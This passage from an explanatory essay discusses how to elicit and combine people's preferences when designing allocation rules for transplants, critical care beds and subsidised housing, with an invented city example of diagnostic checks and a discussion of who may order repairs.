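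Hospitals also change their behavior in response to the rules. In 2018 the US gave higher priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device that helps a failing heart, and the share of transplant patients who had been on one rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, though some of them may have needed it. A simulator that replays old records can't predict such a shift. When people are asked about outcomes, the computer has to find a rule that achieves them, so an error in the simulator can do more damage than if people had chosen the rule themselves. A single wrong assumption about blood types misled the US lung committee, even though it was using its simulator only to check a score.

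### What outcome totals leave out

People may also care about how a system treats individuals, regardless of its overall outcomes. In the UK, children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and they waited five times longer. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that the health service announced a change on 2 December 2026 after pressure from doctors and families. Outcome questions could capture part of this complaint if profiles included children's waiting times, but the heart study covered only adults.

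Age raises a similar problem among adults. David Robinson, who has studied the redesign of the US kidney rules, told Marketplace that doctors had wanted to maximise total years of life. He considers this unfair because the youngest and healthiest patients would always come first. Participants in the heart study gave life years the highest weight, but they could not tell from the six outcomes how old the recipients would be.

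Adding more outcomes would help with both examples, but each added outcome makes the profiles harder to read. Broad groups can also hide losses among some of their members. In the survey's figures, "hard-to-match" patients made up about half of the waiting list, so the group's transplant rate could rise because more type O patients got hearts, even if fewer patients with antibodies against nearly every donor got them.

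Some concerns don't fit into an outcome. Two policies could have the same totals even if one broke ties by lottery and the other favored the patient whose surgeon complained the most. The view that past donors have earned priority isn't about totals either. Patients may also want to know why they were passed over, and a neural network's choice is harder to explain than one based on a list of points.

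Asking people about outcomes captures some priorities about an allocation rule as a whole that comparing individual patients can miss, such as wanting disadvantaged groups to get a fair share of transplants. But if someone wants equal transplant rates, a weighted sum misrepresents that priority, because it rewards raising a disadvantaged group's rate beyond equality as much as raising it towards equality.

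A transplant network could ask people about outcomes to set the objective, and about individual patients to find rules that every policy must follow, such as never ranking a child behind an adult in the same condition. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that their method could learn from an ideal allocation that obeys fairness constraints. Each constraint would lower the best attainable score or leave it unchanged, and the network could show people any drop before they decided whether to keep the constraint.

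## Checks that locate a failure and the repairs that follow

When an organisation suspects its decision model is wrong, there are usually several possible causes, and the repair for one can be useless for another. Asking people more questions helps if their answers are noisy, but not if every question leaves out the same important fact. The table gives a check and a repair for each of the seven jobs in building a system. Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on a single system.

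| Job | What to measure | Sign of trouble | Repair | Evidence for the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose whom to ask | Each group's share of the panel and of the people affected | A group is missing or far below its share | Recruit through services the group already uses | Proposed |
| Choose the features | Choices between real cases with identical features | Most people pick the same case | Add the missing feature and ask new questions | Proposed, though people have helped choose features |
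| Write the questions | How often people repeat an answer | Low agreement in one group | Choose questions better, offer "undecided", ask again another day | Better-chosen questions tested with people, "undecided" simulated, asking again proposed |
| Fit the models | Held-out accuracy by group, compared with its ceiling | A wide gap | Use a formula that allows thresholds | Tested on people's recorded answers, with a gain of at most one point |
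| Combine the models | Share of disputed cases each group wins | Less than its share of the vote | Use a proportional voting rule | Simulated |
| Write the operating rule | Results of a replay on past cases | The rule misses a minimum set beforehand | Change the rule, for example by reserving places | Simulated |
| Monitor the rule | Live results against a forecast | A gap too large for chance | Correct the simulator, then the rule | Used in US lung allocation |

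An invented example shows how the checks fit together. Suppose a city rents out 600 subsidised flats a year and has several thousand applicants, of whom 60% are single adults, 30% are families, and 10% are people who have just left a hospital or prison ("leavers"). The stated objective is to house the people at greatest risk while giving every group a reasonable chance.

### From the panel to the fitted models

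The city emails its applicants, and 40 join a panel: 26 single adults, 14 people from families and no leavers. Chance is unlikely to explain the missing leavers, since a random draw of 40 would include none only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). The city recruits ten leavers through hospital discharge teams and probation officers, because results from four or five people would be too erratic to use. Leavers now make up 20% of the panel but will get only 10% of the vote. Recruitment may well take longer than the modelling. Kim, Balloli and colleagues write in *RelAItionship Building* that finding and engaging all the relevant groups is still a practical challenge.

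The city plans to describe applicants by age, months homeless, health risk and number of children. To check whether anything is missing, it finds pairs of real, anonymised case files that match on all four features and asks the 50-member panel to choose between the applicants in each pair. If the features covered everything that mattered, the choices would split about evenly, as with coin tosses, and each applicant would nearly always get between 18 and 32 votes. In one pair, 41 members pick the applicant whose temporary bed runs out in a week.

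Held-out accuracy can't reveal this gap. The invented profiles in the survey never mention the bed, so a model can predict choices between them very well without it. The existing answers contain no information about how much the bed should count, so the city has to add the feature and write new questions.

Each member then answers 60 questions. The city fits a model to 40 of the answers and tests it on the other 20. It asks ten of the test questions again on another day. The ceiling in the next table is the highest accuracy any model could reach, given how often people give the same answer when asked again.

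| Group | People | Repeat agreement | Ceiling | Held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single adults | 26 | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Families | 14 | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| Leavers | 10 | 68% | 80% | 77% |
| Whole panel | 50 | 79% | 88% | 81% |

The overall accuracy looks tolerable, but it hides two problems. The leavers' models are within three points of their ceiling, so a better formula could hardly help. The leavers' answers are noisy, and the city should find out why before it concludes that leavers have weak preferences. *Whose?*, a chapter of the Stanford textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, lists fatigue, time pressure and cultural norms among the reasons people's behaviour can differ from what they want. Someone answering on a phone in a discharge lounge might answer more consistently in a quiet room.

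Families give the same answer to a repeated question as often as single adults do, yet their models fall 16 points short of the ceiling. That gap is well outside the margin of error, which is about five points with 280 test answers from families. The models may have been fitted to too few answers, or they may have the wrong form. To find out, the city refits them using only 20 of each person's 40 answers. Accuracy is 73%, almost the same as with 40, so more answers of the same kind would probably add little.

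Several parents then explain that they care whether an applicant has children, not how many. When the city replaces the number of children with a yes-or-no feature, accuracy for families rises to 85%. Gains in practice may be much smaller, as they were when Cousins and colleagues tried more flexible rules on kidney choices.

Acting on the parents' remark requires changing the formula, whereas "you picked the wrong person in this pair" would only add one more answer for the formula to fit. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) presents a taxonomy that matches kinds of expert feedback with the changes developers can make.

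### Choosing questions when answers are unreliable

Noisy answers do more damage when each question depends on the previous ones, because an early mistake can misdirect the questions that follow. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) designed a method that allows for such mistakes. They had in mind agencies like the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, whose policymakers told them that they repeatedly struggled to work out their own values. At the time, the city had more than 66,000 homeless people each night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year.

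The method helps someone choose from a list of complete policies, each described by its outcomes. It assumes that the person scores a policy by a weighted sum, and it keeps track of every set of weights that could explain their answers so far. It then recommends the policy with the best guaranteed score, meaning the score under the least favourable of those weights:

recommended policy = the x that maximises (the minimum of u·x over all remaining weights u)

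For example, suppose three housing policies have these scores for efficiency and fairness: X (0.9, 0.2), Y (0.5, 0.5) and Z (0.2, 0.9). Before the person answers any questions, they might care only about efficiency or only about fairness. X and Z could therefore be worth as little as 0.2 to them, so the method recommends Y, which is worth 0.5 however they weigh the two.

The method next asks the question whose least helpful answer leaves the highest guarantee. If the person compares X with Z and picks X, the weight on efficiency is at least 0.5, so X is worth at least 0.55. If the person picks Z, Z is likewise worth at least 0.55. Comparing X with Y is worse because the guarantee stays at 0.5 if the person picks X, so the method asks about X and Z. Other adaptive methods mostly try to reduce uncertainty about the weights, including uncertainty that doesn't affect the recommendation.

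To allow for inconsistency, the method treats "X over Z" as showing only that X's score is no more than a small amount ε below Z's. The total of these allowances over k answers can't exceed

Γ = 2σ√k × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where σ is the typical size of an error, p is the required confidence that the limit covers the person's errors, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which comes from the normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.18 after one answer and 0.57 after ten. It grows more slowly than the number of answers because random errors partly cancel out.

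In the example, with an allowance of 0.18, someone who picks X over Z might put a weight of only 0.37 on efficiency. X would then be worth 0.46, so after this one answer the method still recommends Y, the safe compromise.

Vayanos and colleagues found that their method beat existing ones in simulations. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested it with people. They asked participants to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and helping to decide which COVID-19 patients should get critical care beds.

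The researchers randomly generated 25 policies that scored patients by age and days spent waiting for a bed, then simulated the results of each using UK data from April to July 2020. Participants saw 14 figures per policy: life years saved, overall survival, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed for each of six age groups. The algorithm also used two measures of inequality between age groups, but the researchers didn't show participants these measures because they are hard to interpret. Participants therefore compared outcomes, as in the heart transplant study, but every option was the simulated result of an actual rule.

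Of 250 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 193 remained after repeat attempts, rushed answers and other suspect responses were removed. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random, in either order, with three short puzzles in between to clear their minds. The computer used each set of ten answers to find the policy with the best guaranteed result. Finally, each person chose between the two policies without knowing where they came from.

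Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the robust questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues report this as 21% more users, which is the 33-person difference divided by 155. The result would be unlikely if people had picked at random (p < 0.01). But the other 38 people were indifferent or had received the same recommendation twice, so only about half of all participants preferred the robust method's policy.

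This is good evidence that the method chooses better questions than chance does, but weaker evidence that people ended up with a policy they would endorse. The best of 25 random policies may still be poor, and the researchers don't claim that either recommendation was anyone's favourite. Participants averaged 6.5 minutes in total on the 21 comparisons and the puzzles, which is very little time to weigh 28 figures per question. About half said they worked in healthcare, a surprisingly high share for that website. Johnston and colleagues suggest treating a recommendation as a starting point to refine, and letting stakeholders choose the features in an initial round.

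The invented city could use this method to choose between complete letting rules, but the method would be less useful for scoring applicants one by one. The city should also compare the results by group. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo warn in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their Stanford textbook, that choosing questions for efficiency may systematically underserve minorities.

### Combining, replaying and monitoring

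The city averages the weights within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their shares of applicants. It checks the result on 1,000 pairs of past applicants. In 400 of these pairs, the leavers' model ranks the two applicants in the opposite order from the other groups' models. The combined rule matches the leavers' model in 20 of those 400 pairs, or 5%, although the leavers have a 10% share in the combination.

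A formula in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* helps explain the shortfall. If cases differ equally in every direction, two sets of weights agree on a pair with probability 1 − angle/180°, where the angle is the one between the two sets. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, the angle is 72°. Averaging the weights then settles about 8% of the disputes, or 32, in favor of a 10% minority.

The other 12 disputes are lost because the leavers answer less consistently, which makes their fitted weights smaller. If leavers make their usual choice 80% of the time and everyone else does so 90% of the time, the leavers' weights will be about 63% as large (ln 4 ÷ ln 9). Scaling every group's weights to the same size would recover them. Only a different voting rule could raise the number from 32 to 40.

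In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) propose comparing several ways of compromising between groups instead of choosing one in advance. Their software, which they tested on two real-world case studies, scores each one on measures that the users choose. The software assumes that nobody misstates their preferences, and someone still has to decide how much each measure counts.

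A group's influence over the rule is separate from the number of flats it receives, so the city also replays last year's lettings under the rule. It first asks each panel member for the lowest acceptable share of flats for leavers and takes the median, which nobody can move far by naming an extreme figure. The median is 5%, or 30 flats, but leavers get only 12 in the replay.

The city tries reserving 30 flats for them. In a second replay, the share of flats going to the fifth of applicants with the highest health risk falls from 71% to 69%. The panel sees both versions of the year, without labels, and chooses the one with the reserve.

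Before launch, the city publishes a forecast that it will make 15 offers to leavers in the first six months and that 13 or 14 will be accepted. Staff make the 15 offers, but leavers accept only six. If each leaver had a 90% chance of accepting, the probability of six or fewer acceptances would be about three in a million.

The city then reruns the simulator with the actual applicants and flats. The new forecast is still 13 or 14, so the simulator is wrong. Had it been close to six, an unusual mix of flats or people could have explained the miss. The number of offers was right and staff followed the list, so the error must be in the assumption about acceptance. Leavers explain that many of the flats were too far from their clinics or probation offices. The city corrects the simulator, but it also has to return to the choice of features and ask whether distance should count.

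Publishing the forecast beforehand matters because people can easily find reasons afterwards why they should have expected six acceptances. The US lung committee found its blood type error after live results similarly conflicted with a forecast.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Repeat agreement | Held-out accuracy | Result that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing feature | High | Close to the ceiling | People firmly prefer one of two real cases with identical features |
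| Noisy answers | Low | Low, but close to the ceiling | Better conditions or repeated questions raise agreement |
| Wrong model form | High | Well below the ceiling | A different formula closes the gap and more answers don't |
| Unfair aggregation | High | Close to the ceiling in every group | The combined rule overrides one group in nearly all disputes |
| Faulty simulator | Any | Any | The forecast stays wrong after a rerun with actual arrivals |

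Real systems will rarely match one row this neatly. In the city, noisy answers also weakened the leavers' position in the average, so someone who looked only at the disputes might have blamed the voting rule alone. It makes sense to repair the earliest fault first and then rerun every later check, because a new feature changes the weights, the disputes and the replay.

Small groups are harder to diagnose. The leavers' repeat agreement is based on 100 repeated answers, so its margin of error is at least nine points either way. That many answers are enough to distinguish 68% from 82%, but not from 75%.

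### Who may order a repair

The city's staff can see the test results, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide what counts as a repair. Scaling the weights changes who gets a flat, even though it looks like a technical correction.

Feffer and colleagues offer guidelines for judging how much say participants really have. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), which applies their framework to public surveys about AI, shows what seven of its ten axes cover:

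- representation: who takes part, and whether claims about the sample are accurate
- stage: how early or late in development people have a say
- setting: where they take part, and on what terms
- resources: what the process costs, including fair payment
- communication: whether participants can talk to the researchers and learn the results
- elicitation: whether people answer once or several times, and by how many methods
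- conflict resolution: whether participants discuss disagreements or the researchers simply average them

The city does fairly well on elicitation, since its panel answers questions on different days, discusses case files and sees replays. It would do badly on communication if it never told the panel about the six acceptances. Public surveys often fall short on communication too. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* reviewed 44 papers, of which 38 reported no testing of the materials before the main study.

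According to Vineis and colleagues, Feffer and colleagues also object that participation often ends with a fixed set of preferences that never becomes part of how the system makes decisions or is governed. A panel has this problem if it can answer questions but can't order a repair.

Bachmann and colleagues go further and list the points in development where a group could decide. After authorising a use, stakeholders could help decide on the data, the labels, the type of model, the training objective, the values used to adjust the model, the launch, and the information and principles that guide the system in use. Stakeholders would set the measures and minimum results for launch at the beginning, as the city did with its 5%. Bachmann and colleagues recognise that people may still disagree about whether a system has met a minimum, so the group may need to decide that too.

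They also turn principles from voting theory into rates that an organisation can measure. To test "participation", for instance, the city would rerun its decisions without the leavers' models and count how often the leavers prefer the new result. With averaged weights the count is zero, because adding a group's scores can only move a decision to an option that the group scores at least as highly. The rule therefore passes on participation, but it fails on proportionality because the leavers still win only 5% of disputes.

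The framework is conceptual, and Bachmann and colleagues did not test it with participants. They also leave out monitoring because they consider it mainly a matter for larger-scale governance, so they don't establish who may order a repair after launch, when most of the evidence arrives. They suggest that stakeholders should decide how much say each group has, perhaps through a council advised by experts, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override stakeholders.

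A workable division of responsibility would let staff fix data errors and software faults at once, provided they publish the change and its effect on each group. The panel would decide on changes to features, weights, minimums or the voting rule, subject to approval by a publicly accountable body. Anyone responsible for monitoring could suspend the current rule and restore the previous one while the others decide.

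The boundary will sometimes be hard to draw. For example, the repair to the lung score's handling of blood type moved an estimated five deaths from one set of patients to another. If a repair takes something away from a group, that group should have a chance to respond, even when the fault was purely technical.

### When to ask again

The city can correct a simulator or a mistyped weight without asking the panel again, because the panel's wishes haven't changed. It needs new answers when it adds a feature, since the old ones can't be used to set that feature's weight. It should also ask again if people learn something about the consequences that might have changed their choices, as happened when lung committee members saw their ratings converted into miles.

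Bachmann and colleagues would require separate authorisation each time an organisation uses a system for a new purpose. For example, people who agreed that health risk should decide who gets a flat have not agreed to its use in deciding evictions.

Values can also drift without any obvious event. Asking again on another day, as Boerstler and colleagues recommend, can't detect changes over years. Follow-up seems to be rare. Only one of the 44 papers in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* reported several rounds of the same survey.

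The city could repeat the ten test questions every year. When its panel answered the same questions twice within a few days, the answers matched 79% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points for 500 repeated answers. If agreement with last year's answers fell to 70%, people's views would probably have changed, and the city should find out why before refitting anything. It should also bring in current applicants to replace members who have since been housed. The new members' answers may differ even if nobody has changed their mind.

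Whether a shift in the answers justifies changing the rule depends on how much it would change the allocations. The city can fit models to the new answers and use them to rerun the year's allocations. If five of the 600 flats would go to someone else, the city could reasonably keep the old weights until the next review. If 60 would, the panel should see both sets of allocations and choose again.
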